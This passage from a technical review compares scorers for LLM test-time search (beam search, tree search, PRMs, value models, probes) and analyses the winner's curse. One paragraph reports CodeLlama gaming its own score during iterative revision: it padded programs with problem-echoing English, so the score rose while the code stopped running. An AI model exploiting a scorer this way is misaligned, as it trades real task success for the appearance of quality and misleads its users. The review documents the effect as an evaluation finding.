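Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use the winner's curse to estimate how wide a beam search should be. In their model, one of $n$ candidates is right and the other $n-1$ are wrong. The right one is better by a quality gap $\Delta$, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The right candidate's score is a single draw, so it has no bias. The best wrong score is the maximum of $n-1$ draws, which adds about

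$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

Setting this bonus equal to the gap gives the largest pool for which the right candidate still has the higher expected score:

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In their beam search, each of $k$ partial solutions gets $k$ continuations, so the pool has $k^2$ candidates and the largest safe width is the square root of $\hat n$, rounded down.

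| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Largest pool | Beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The safe width grows quickly as the scorer improves. Halving the noise raises it from one to two if $\Delta/\sigma$ starts at 1, and from two to nine if $\Delta/\sigma$ starts at 1.5.

The limit is conservative for three reasons. Beam search keeps $k$ candidates, so it drops the right one only if at least $k$ wrong ones score higher. Real pools also often contain more than one right candidate. Finally, the formula overestimates the bonus for small pools. With fifteen wrong candidates it gives $2.33\sigma$, while the exact average is $1.74\sigma$.

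Dalal and colleagues also conclude that beyond $\hat n$ a search is expected to do worse than writing a single solution. That doesn't follow from their model, because the formula compares the right candidate with the best wrong one, not with a random choice. Take $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, where $\hat n$ is 2.6. With four candidates, the right one scores highest 55% of the time, while a random pick is right 25% of the time. With sixteen, the right one scores highest 26% of the time, against 6% for a random pick. The formula marks the point where the best wrong candidate usually outscores the right one, but selection can still be much better than chance beyond it.

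The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful. Dalal and colleagues justify it by noting that the policy samples the candidates independently and the scorer reads each in a separate pass. But the same scorer reads every candidate, so if it tends to overrate the step "There are 34 multiples of 3", it will overrate every candidate that contains that miscount.

### Perplexity against a process reward model

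To test the idea, Dalal and colleagues ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One scorer was the policy's own perplexity, where lower is better, and the other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
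|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

At width 1 the program makes no selection, so the small differences between the two width-1 columns are due to chance. At width 4, perplexity left Qwen's score about the same and lowered the other two models' scores by 5.4 and 3.9 points, while the PRM added 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, but the difference between the two scorers is much clearer.

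The experiment supports the claim that whether width helps depends on the scorer, but it doesn't test the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, and inferred the safe widths from the results. They also stopped at width 4, where one subject with one random seed took about a week on one graphics processor, so the PRM's turning point is unknown. The perplexity score covered the question and everything written so far, which dilutes the effect of the newest step, whereas the PRM score covered only that step.

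Independent noise would leave the search at least as good as choosing at random, so it can't explain the losses if they are real. In that case, perplexity must have favoured wrong steps. In one biology question, the search kept a path to a wrong answer over a path to the right one because its score was better by 0.009. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins, and comparing widths 1 and 2 in a small pilot, before running a wider search.

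The gains from power sampling, which also relies on the model's probabilities, need not contradict this. Karan and Du's sampler compares longer continuations and can rewrite early text, whereas this beam search chooses after each step and can't recover what it drops. Most of power sampling's gain also came from a lower temperature, and the single solutions in Dalal and colleagues' test were already sampled at a reduced temperature. On harder problems the gain may disappear. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.8% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding, and 10.0% of 90 earlier ones, compared with 11.1%. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

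### Over-optimistic probabilities

The damage can be far greater when the search chooses single tokens. *Supervised Optimism Correction* treats the model's logits as estimates of future reward, an idea from the theory of next-token training. If those estimates were exact and only the finished answer earned a reward, the total log probability of a partial text would equal the estimated value of its latest token minus a constant for the problem. Beam search keeps the texts with the highest total log probability, so it would then be keeping those with the highest estimated value. But the model is trained on the states in its examples, and beam search visits many others. When the model overrates an unfamiliar state, the search favors it.

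The researchers compared greedy decoding with a beam search that kept five texts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with each method, and its last row shows the results for a model trained with their correction.

| Model | GSM8K: greedy | GSM8K: beam | MATH500: greedy | MATH500: beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-1.5B, base | 48.7 | 56.1 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, base | 77.0 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
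| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 87.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned with correction | 86.7 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |

Beam search cut the 7-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 54.6% to 8.8%. It helped the smallest model, so a stronger policy doesn't guarantee a score that is safer to search with. Overestimated values may not fully explain the collapse, because the search ranks texts by total log probability without correcting for length, and the known bias towards short answers could also have contributed.

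The correction adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that raises the estimated value of every state in the worked solutions. The term doesn't apply to other states, so the search should be less likely to select them. With about 10,300 worked solutions as training data, the correction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's beam search score by 19 points on MATH500 and 33 on GSM8K. Much of that gain recovers accuracy that the search itself had lost. The fairest baseline is greedy decoding after ordinary fine-tuning. The corrected search beat it by 4.4 points on MATH500 and 0.6 on GSM8K, but scored 0.5 points lower on a set of Chinese entrance-exam questions.

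### How accurate a judge must be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how much scoring error a tree search can tolerate. They built an artificial judge that had access to the right answer and reversed its score at random in a chosen fraction of cases. CodeLlama-13B generated programs for GSM8K problems and database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks. The judge guided either tree search or *re-ranking*, which is best-of-N with five complete programs.

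Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge's accuracy was 80% or lower. It improved sharply at 90%, and only then outperformed re-ranking. On the database tasks, even re-ranking needed about 80% accuracy to beat greedy decoding.

The winner's curse helps explain the high threshold. This tree search completes each partial program several times and gives the new step the highest score among the completions. Suppose a step leads to five wrong completions. A judge that reverses 20% of its verdicts will approve at least one of them 67% of the time, and a judge that reverses 10% will do so 41% of the time. One false approval gives the step a perfect score, and the search then commits to it.

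Chen and colleagues also measured real judges, using P(True) as the score. The table shows how often each judge gave the correct program in a pair the higher score.

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

These accuracies are now out of date. GPT-4-Turbo had already passed 90% on GSM8K, and GPT-5 judges prepared plans nearly perfectly. The 90% threshold is more durable, but it doesn't apply to every setup because it comes from one kind of tree search and a judge whose errors were random. A real judge makes some of its errors consistently, so a search can find and exploit them.

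CodeLlama's scores for its own programs directly test a model's own value signal. On Spider, greedy decoding solved 62.3% of the tasks, re-ranking by the self-score solved 57.5%, and tree search solved 55.5%. On Bird, greedy decoding solved 16.0% and the other two methods each solved 13.3%. Selecting programs by this score was therefore worse than not selecting at all. The model often gave higher scores to queries that would not run. Showing it the result of running each query raised its pairwise accuracy to 83.6% on Spider and 79.6% on Bird. With these results, re-ranking solved 65.5% of the Spider tasks and tree search 62.5%, while on Bird re-ranking solved 21.0% and tree search 22.7%. Without the execution results, tree search took 296 seconds per Bird task and re-ranking took 17.

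A third method shows how a search exploits a consistent error. CodeLlama repeatedly revised its program and kept the revision it scored highest. It solved 10.2% of GSM8K problems this way, against 39.4% with greedy decoding. The model copied its program and added explanations in plain English instead of fixing the code. The explanations repeated words from the problem, which raised the score, but the result no longer ran as a program.

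### Ahead at first, then behind

If scoring errors mislead a wide search more than a narrow one, a search should lose its advantage as it grows. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) observed this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* with two seven-billion-parameter policies. They guided beam search with either a PRM or a value model initialized from the policy's weights and trained to predict whether a partial solution would succeed. Both were separate networks, but a policy's own signal should have the same problem if its errors are similar.

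They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage search gained or lost compared with sampling the same number of solutions independently, for the value model and the policy DeepSeekMath-7B. The levels are MATH's difficulty ratings, from easiest to hardest.

| Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
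|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

Search was ahead at every difficulty level with one finished solution but behind at every level with 32. It was furthest behind on the hardest problems, where people most want help from search. When the researchers left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the deficit at that level grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. Search fell behind even though it wrote much more text, generating eight candidates for each partial solution it kept.

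Comparing methods by coverage, the chance that at least one solution is right, puts search at some disadvantage. Variety raises that chance, and solutions that grow from a few shared beginnings vary less than independent ones. Coverage also doesn't measure how well a method picks the right solution at the end. Independent sampling needs a score to do this unless a program can check the answers. These results therefore don't show that wide search gives worse final answers than voting or best-of-N.

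Yu and colleagues show that bad selection is the main cause of the lost coverage. They ran rollouts from the candidates to find out which could still lead to a right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the program had at some point discarded every such candidate. When they looked at the first round alone and raised the number of candidates to 256, viable candidates appeared for more problems, but the scorers' success in keeping one barely rose, and sometimes fell.

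### Relying less on the ranking

Dalal and colleagues propose, but did not test, subtracting the expected bias from the highest score. This can't change which candidate in a pool ranks first, though it could make scores from pools of different sizes easier to compare.

There is some evidence that adding chance to the selection helps. Yu and colleagues replaced the strict ranking with a random draw that favoured high scores, and measured how often at least one viable candidate survived a round. In their MATH experiment, the survival rate was 2.8 points higher than under strict ranking when the draw followed the scores closely, and 6.1 points higher when it nearly ignored them, making a candidate scored 1 only about 11% more likely to be drawn first than one scored 0. The random draw probably helped because the scorer's top picks resembled one another. The researchers tested individual rounds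 of selection, so they don't show how much this would improve a whole search.

### Going back

A program could also undo its mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies samplers that aim to write what the policy would write if we kept only its correct solutions. This is easy with exact values. At each point, the sampler multiplies the policy's probability for each next step by the value of the state it leads to, then draws a step in proportion to the result. If the values are slightly wrong, the errors build up.

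In one of their examples, the policy writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a text is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high after every a. The sampler then writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, that makes about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, while chance alone would seldom move the count by more than 100. Every text is still correct, but texts with many a's are too common. In another example, the estimate lags one step behind the true value, so it gives every possible next step the same score and can't guide a sampler that only moves forward.

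The VGB method lets the sampler delete its last step. Going back has a weight equal to the current state's estimated value, and each possible next step has a weight equal to its probability times the estimated value of the state it leads to. After a random pause, which only the mathematics requires, the sampler chooses a move with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose there are two possible next steps, each with probability 0.5, leading to states valued at 0.1 and 0.3. If the current state is valued at 0.2, which is consistent with those values, the weights are 0.2 for going back and 0.05 and 0.15 for going forward, so the sampler goes back half the time. If the scorer overrates the current state at 0.6, the sampler goes back 75% of the time, because the forward weights depend on the next states' values and stay the same.

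Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB approaches the right distribution even if every value is wrong by a constant factor, provided the program can check finished answers exactly. A search on a new problem usually lacks such a check, but a weaker guarantee still holds if the errors are moderate on average over correct solutions. Because VGB can go back, the number of moves grows at least with the square of the solution's length, so a 20-step solution could take hundreds.

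The experiments covered strings of matching brackets, short Python test cases and several artificial tasks, but no mathematics. On the bracket task, none of the simpler samplers beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. On the Python task, VGB reproduced the mix of text lengths more faithfully than a forward-only sampler, but used more computation. These results support the theory well but provide little evidence about hard reasoning problems.

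Log-ratio scores also have a theoretical advantage. Their values are consistent from step to step because they are exact soft values of some reward. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors in consistent values don't build up over the length of the text, even without backtracking. However, consistency doesn't ensure that the implied reward is the right one.

### Measuring the scorer's uncertainty

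Search could rely less on inaccurate scores if the scorer also estimated how uncertain each score was. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) gave the value model ten slightly different output layers in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, a follow-up to their work on scaling flaws. The layers' scores should be similar on text that resembles the training data and differ more elsewhere. To choose each candidate, the program draws a random mixture of the layers and takes the candidate that this mixture scores highest. Suppose one state has an estimated value of 0.7 with almost no uncertainty, and another has 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Assuming independent errors, the program would choose the second in about 31% of draws, whereas a strict ranking would never choose it.

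They tested this on GSM8K with the model Mistral 7B. The table gives coverage in percent.

| Finished solutions | Independent sampling | Ordinary value search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 |
| 8 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 90.5 |

With 16 solutions, the new method recovered almost everything ordinary search had lost, but it only matched independent sampling. With one solution, it lost 7.6 points, because the best guess matters more there than keeping alternatives.

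*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in final accuracy from a search that accounts for uncertainty in the PRM's scores. The PRM scores each state several times while parts of its network are randomly switched off (*dropout*), and the spread of the scores serves as a measure of uncertainty. In one example, the PRM gave a wrong step 0.85 and a right one 0.76, but the variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the right one. The search runs extra scoring passes on candidates that are both uncertain and promising, then generates more continuations from those with the highest average scores.

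The cleanest evidence comes from running their search with and without the uncertainty estimate. With three pairings of policy and PRM, the estimate raised accuracy on MATH500 by 2.1, 4.3 and 6.8 points, averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 candidates. The largest gain, from 57.7% to 64.5%, came with Llama-3.1-8B and the Math-Shepherd PRM. Best-of-N reached 61.0% with this pair, so the search beat it only when using the uncertainty estimate. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the gains were 2.8 to 7.4 points, or about one or two problems.

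Both methods use separate scorers, and neither paper tests a policy's own signal. A probe with several output layers, or asking the model for its judgment several times, should allow similar estimates. But repetition removes only the part of the error that changes between attempts. Arbuzov calculates that $k$ judges whose biases have a correlation of $\rho$ reduce bias only as much as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent judges. At a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent ones. Twelve verdicts from the model that wrote the step could be that correlated, and if they all accept the same miscount, their agreement will make the score look reliable.

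## Direct comparisons with a separate reward model

A model that scores its own steps needs no second network and, according to Wei and colleagues, relies less on outside data. Measuring how much accuracy this loses requires using the model's own signal and the separate reward model to guide the same policy through the same search. Dalal and colleagues did this with perplexity and a PRM, and the PRM scored 4 to 13 points higher at width 4. The step probe's search test compared it only with other signals from the model itself and with simple baselines. Two studies from late 2026 add matched results for token confidence and for a probe.

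### Token confidence and a PRM in the same search

In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran beam search and MCTS with two scores. One was the average log probability of all the tokens written so far, which they call model confidence. The other came from a PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Beam search scored 16 candidates per round and kept four, while MCTS ran for 100 iterations. Every search ended with a majority vote among its finished solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

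| Policy and search | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: PRM | MATH500: confidence | MATH500: PRM | AIME 2024: confidence | AIME 2024: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beam | 89.2 | 91.3 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MCTS | 90.1 | 92.0 | 61.4 | 63.0 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam | 98.0 | 97.5 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | 98.0 | 98.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 26.7 | 16.0 |

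With the 8-billion-parameter policy, the PRM led in all six comparisons, by one to two points. Each lead could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all six. With Qwen3-32B, the PRM never led, probably because it has a quarter of the policy's parameters and is based on an older model, so it may contain less knowledge relevant to the problems.

The comparisons use the same search settings for both methods, but not the same number of tokens or amount of time. On MATH500, MCTS with Qwen3-32B generated about 134,000 tokens per problem when guided by confidence and 28,000 when guided by the PRM, so confidence used almost five times as many tokens for its four-point lead. With the smaller policy, beam search took 235 seconds per MATH500 problem with confidence and 151 with the PRM. A score that needs no extra computation can therefore still increase the total if it steers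 the search into longer text. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may be why searching for high average probability produces longer text.

Huang and colleagues also found that most continuations sampled from the same state were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their embeddings. Choosing among near-copies can't improve results much, so the small gaps in the table may be due to the similarity of the candidates as much as to the quality of the scores. The study didn't include a plain majority vote with the same number of tokens, so it doesn't show whether search guided by either score does better than voting.

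### A seven-billion-parameter PRM and a small probe

ReProbe is a small transformer that uses the policy's hidden states over a whole step to predict whether the step is correct. In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) trained it on labels from another language model or from the policy itself. For Qwen3-8B, it detected bad steps with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.604, compared with 0.509 for a linear probe. They report that a ReProbe with fewer than 10 million parameters verified steps as well as PRMs up to 810 times its size and made beam search 2.6 to 25 times faster.

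A later study involving some of the same researchers is less favourable to the probe. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) guided Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with either ReProbe or Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM from Zhang and colleagues' work on step labels. They used two scores from each kind of verifier, the probability $C$ that the latest step is correct and the probability $Q$ that the solution so far will end in the right answer.

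Each ReProbe has at most 19 million parameters, far fewer than the PRM. For $C$, it was trained on about 32,000 solutions in which GPT-4.1 had marked the first wrong step, whereas the PRM had already been trained on a much larger set of step labels. For $Q$, both were trained on ten rollouts per prefix.

Fadeeva and colleagues' own search method, VGSC, selects steps randomly instead of by strict ranking. The policy proposes a step, and the program accepts it with probability $(CQ)^{\alpha}$. After five rejections, the program draws one of the five rejected steps, giving higher-scoring steps better odds. If a step has $C = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.6$, the program accepts it 54% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, but only 0.2% of the time with $\alpha = 10$. At $\alpha = 10$, the draw therefore usually decides, and a step with $CQ = 0.60$ is about three times as likely to be chosen in it as one with $CQ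 = 0.54$. The program generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and the estimated computation per problem in trillions of operations.

| Method | PRM: accuracy (%) | PRM: computation | ReProbe: accuracy (%) | ReProbe: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9 | 2.1 | 42.1 | 2.2 |
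| Majority vote among 25 | 56.2 | 44.6 | 55.5 | 48.4 |
| Vote among 25, weighted by $C$ | 59.4 | 253.1 | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| Beam search by $Q$ | 58.7 | 211.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 |
| VGSC, $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1 | 290.2 | 54.9 | 34.9 |

The first two rows use no verifier, so they should agree across the two halves of the table. Single solutions differ by almost six points, so something else differed between the two sets of runs. The votes are much closer, so it is safer to compare each verifier with the vote from its own set of runs.

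On that basis, VGSC with the PRM scored 6.9 points higher than the vote but used 6.5 times as much computation. With ReProbe, it scored 0.6 points lower than the vote and used 28% less computation. At $\alpha = 20$, ReProbe's result rose to 56.2%, slightly ahead of its vote. The computation used with the PRM would be enough for a vote among roughly 160 solutions, which Fadeeva and colleagues did not run. But going from 5 to 25 solutions raised the vote's score by only 3.2 points, so a larger vote would probably not match VGSC with the PRM.

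Beam search performed poorly with ReProbe's $Q$ score, especially outside mathematics. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it scored 25.7%, compared with 47.8% for the vote. With the PRM's $Q$ score, beam search beat the vote by 3.3 points on the same benchmark. Both verifiers had learned $Q$ only from mathematics problems, so this result conflicts with the project page's claim that ReProbe transfers to new domains better than PRMs do.

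This comparison is fair for a developer choosing between two existing tools. It is weaker evidence about where the value information lies, because the PRM starts from a network almost five times as large as the policy and was trained on far more labels. Testing a PRM of the policy's own size, trained on the same 32,000 solutions, would separate the effect of where the value information lies from the effects of network size and label count.

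### How good is a PRM as a guide?

Falling slightly short of a PRM matters less if the PRM itself adds little. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested the same seven-billion-parameter PRM with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the policy its developers intended it for. The table gives mean accuracy over 23 sets of mathematics problems and the total number of tokens generated.

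| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4 | 82 |
| Best of 8, by the PRM's score for the last step | 72.7 | 82 |
| Best of 6 next steps at every step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Best of 20 next steps at every step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.9 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 | 652 |

No tree search beat best-of-N, although beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens and MCTS 11 times as many. MCTS did especially badly on one set of multiple-choice questions, scoring 31.7% where best-of-N scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-N 72.6%, a gain of only 0.4 points for 11 times the tokens. This version of MCTS used the PRM only on finished solutions.

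Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring state in the tree, even if that state is near the start. It finished a solution on only 53% of problems, possibly because the PRM tended to score short partial solutions above longer ones, which would keep sending the search back to the start.

Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM estimates value poorly and does worse further from the end of a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This drop is weak evidence by itself, because even perfect values would predict the outcome less well when more of the solution remains to be written. The search results are better evidence. Accuracy did not rise when the PRM had 20 possible next steps to choose from instead of six. And at least one of the eight full solutions was correct on 79.8%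 of problems, seven percentage points more than the share where the PRM picked a correct one.

The PRM also transferred imperfectly. Its scores correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, the two sources of its training problems, than on the other sets. Fadeeva and colleagues saw a related effect when they widened beam search: results held up on MATH but declined on olympiad problems and science questions. These findings all concern one PRM, but it is widely used and had an advantage in both size and labels over a typical probe.

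### A separate value model that works

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, got better results by training a separate model to predict success directly. They had four reasoning models of different sizes write 14 solutions to each of 45,000 mathematics problems. They cut every solution at four random points and had the smallest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write a new ending from each cut. This produced 2.5 million traces with more than 30 billion tokens. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model to predict, from every token of an ending, whether the ending would turn out correct, incorrect or unfinished.

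The method needs only final answers, and one completion per cut is enough. It also avoids dividing long chains of thought into steps, which is hard to do sensibly when a model keeps revising its reasoning. The search generates text in blocks of 4,096 tokens, keeps the better of two continuations at each point, and finishes with a vote weighted by value. The value model scores each block only once, so it adds less than 1% to the computation.

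The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The policy was the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the budget was 256 solutions.

| Scorer | Weighted vote (%) | Search and weighted vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 39.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Model trained on pairs from the same traces, 1.5B | 40.6 | 42.3 |
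| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |

The value model beat both larger PRMs and gained 6.0 points over a plain vote. Weighting the votes added 3.5 of those points, and steering the search added the other 2.5. The long blocks may have helped, since a search that selects less often has fewer chances to discard every good solution.

Search's gain over the plain vote depended on the policy. The gain was 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy and 128 solutions, but only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter policy and 64 solutions. With the larger policy, search scored 7.4 points below the vote on AIME 2025. Using fewer solutions may explain part of the difference. Another likely cause is that the value model had learned the success rates of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rather than the stronger policy's.

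The labels record how the policy's own completions ended, so a probe or a value layer inside that policy could learn from the same data. The experiment didn't test this alternative, so it provides strong evidence for the labels but little evidence about whether the second network is necessary.

### Correctness or expected benefit

Fadeeva and colleagues' results show how much the training target matters. Beam search solved 46.0% of problems with the PRM's $C$ score, which measures whether the steps are correct. This was less than a single solution achieved. Beam search solved 58.7% with the $Q$ score, which came from a copy of the same PRM with its last four layers retrained on rollouts. Ranking by the product of the two scores gave 53.6%, so adding correctness made beam search worse than using $Q$ alone.

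One of their examples shows why. Each term in a sequence is twice the previous one plus 1, and the task is to find how many related numbers can all be prime. The beam search guided by $C$ computed the terms one by one, up to the twenty-first. Nearly every step scored 1.000 because the algebra was right, but none of them made progress toward a proof. VGSC, which also uses $Q$, found the divisibility argument in four steps.

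In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3-4B scorers, one on human step labels and the other on whether finished solutions were right. They used each to guide the same beam search, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy. The search solved 75.2% of MATH500 with the scorer trained on outcomes and 59.8% with the one trained on steps. The training set for outcomes was larger, so the choice of training target may not account for the whole difference.

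Their own method combines both kinds of label. It estimates the probability that each step breaks a sound solution and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If a solution is sound with probability 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.3, the probability that the solution is sound after that step is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.3=0.75$. This lets the score recover after a corrected mistake, which a rule that stops at the first error can't do. The table shows how much each kind of label contributed to the method, measured by beam search accuracy averaged over two benchmarks.

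| Labels | Beam search (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 59.7 | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Both | 72.2 | 65.8 |

Outcome labels helped the search far more than step labels did, though step labels were slightly better for finding errors. Removing the repair probability lowered search performance by 3.3 points, which is consistent with the idea that a state with a mistake can still be worth keeping.

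Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, propose a third target, *gain*. It is the success rate from a prefix minus the success rate from the bare problem:

$$g(x,p)=q(x,p)-q(x,\varnothing).$$

For the first step of a solution, gain equals advantage, but gain still compares later prefixes with the bare problem. The researchers measured gain with a group of small "student" models, averaged the results, and trained a scorer to pick the more useful of two prefixes to the same problem. The data contain 280,000 such pairs from 20,000 solutions. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved by beam searches that started from 4 or 100 samples. All the scorers used the same base network.

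| Training target | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: 4 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: 100 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 4 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 66.4 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 23.0 |
| Correctness linked to the outcome | 67.6 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 65.6 |
| Value | 65.6 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 53.0 |
| Gain | 71.8 | 78.0 | 57.4 | 73.6 |

Scoring steps by gain worked best in every comparison, and its lead over scoring by step correctness or value grew with the size of the search. The scorer trained on step correctness lost 20 points with Llama as the search grew from 4 to 100 samples, a severe case of the winner's curse.

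Gain's advantage over value probably comes from averaging several students, which makes the labels less noisy, and from training only on pairs with a clear enough winner. The subtraction can't explain the advantage, because for any one student, gain subtracts the same bare success rate from every prefix of a problem and so ranks the prefixes in the same order as value. Gain and correctness also differ less than their names suggest. The correctness labels came from Math-Shepherd, so they too are based on rollouts, though its hard labels can't distinguish a promising state from a barely viable one.

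The evidence therefore suggests that expected success is a better target for search than correctness, and that careful labelling matters more than the choice of formula. The same seems to hold for a model's own signals, since Subhnil and colleagues' probes ranked failed solutions more sensibly when trained on rollout success rates.

### Code and agents

Comparisons this close are harder to find outside mathematics. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests PRMs for agents that use tools, on the grounds that a reward at the end of a long run is too sparse to guide each action. The same argument applies to a model's own value signal, which would also have to judge individual actions.

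Mendes and Ritter's shopping experiment is the closest to a matched test for agents. GPT-3.5-turbo scored only one point higher when guided by their trained value model than when guided by its own ratings of its options. For code, CodeLlama's scores for its own database queries were too inaccurate to use until its input included the results of running them. When a candidate can be run, the results may matter more than which model does the scoring.

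### The comparisons side by side

The table combines these results with those of earlier experiments. The entries for log probability against a PRM come from Huang and colleagues, those for ReProbe from Fadeeva and colleagues, and those for the separate PRM and value model from Cinquin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. The results against majority voting in the first two rows come from the step probe's search test. Policies, benchmarks and budgets differ between rows, so the figures show the direction of each comparison but can't be used to rank the rows. A dash means none of these experiments made the comparison.

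| Score | Labels needed | Added computation | Against a separate model | Against majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | None | Almost none | 1 to 2 points behind a PRM with an 8B policy; level or ahead with a 32B policy | 0.8 points behind |
| Log-ratio score | Right or wrong, for finished answers | A pass through the reference model | 2.6 points ahead of a Math-Shepherd PRM in best-of-N | 1.5 points behind |
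| P(True) trained with the policy (RL<sup>V</sup>) | Right or wrong, for finished answers | A short verdict per solution | About as accurate as a separate verifier | 5% ahead when used to weight the vote |
| Value layer in the policy (AlphaMath) | Final answers | Almost none | – | 1 to 4.5 points ahead of a vote among five |
| ReProbe | A judge's step labels, and rollouts | About 3% per token | 7.5 points behind a 7B PRM, each measured from its own vote | 0.6 points behind, with 28% less computation |
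| Separate PRM, 7B | Step labels | A 7B pass over every candidate | – | Beam search 0.5 points ahead, with 2.6 times the tokens |
| Separate value model, 1.5B | Outcomes of 2.5 million traces | Under 1% | 5.5 points ahead of a 7B PRM | 6.0 points ahead with a 1.5B policy; 1.4 with a 14B policy |

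## Reports from large systems

Most of the matched comparisons used policies with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger systems usually describe one finished system and how they built it, and seldom repeat a large training run with a single part changed. Their reports can show that a method was good enough to reach some result, or that a capable team couldn't make it work, but measuring how much a value signal contributed requires also running the system without it.

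### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

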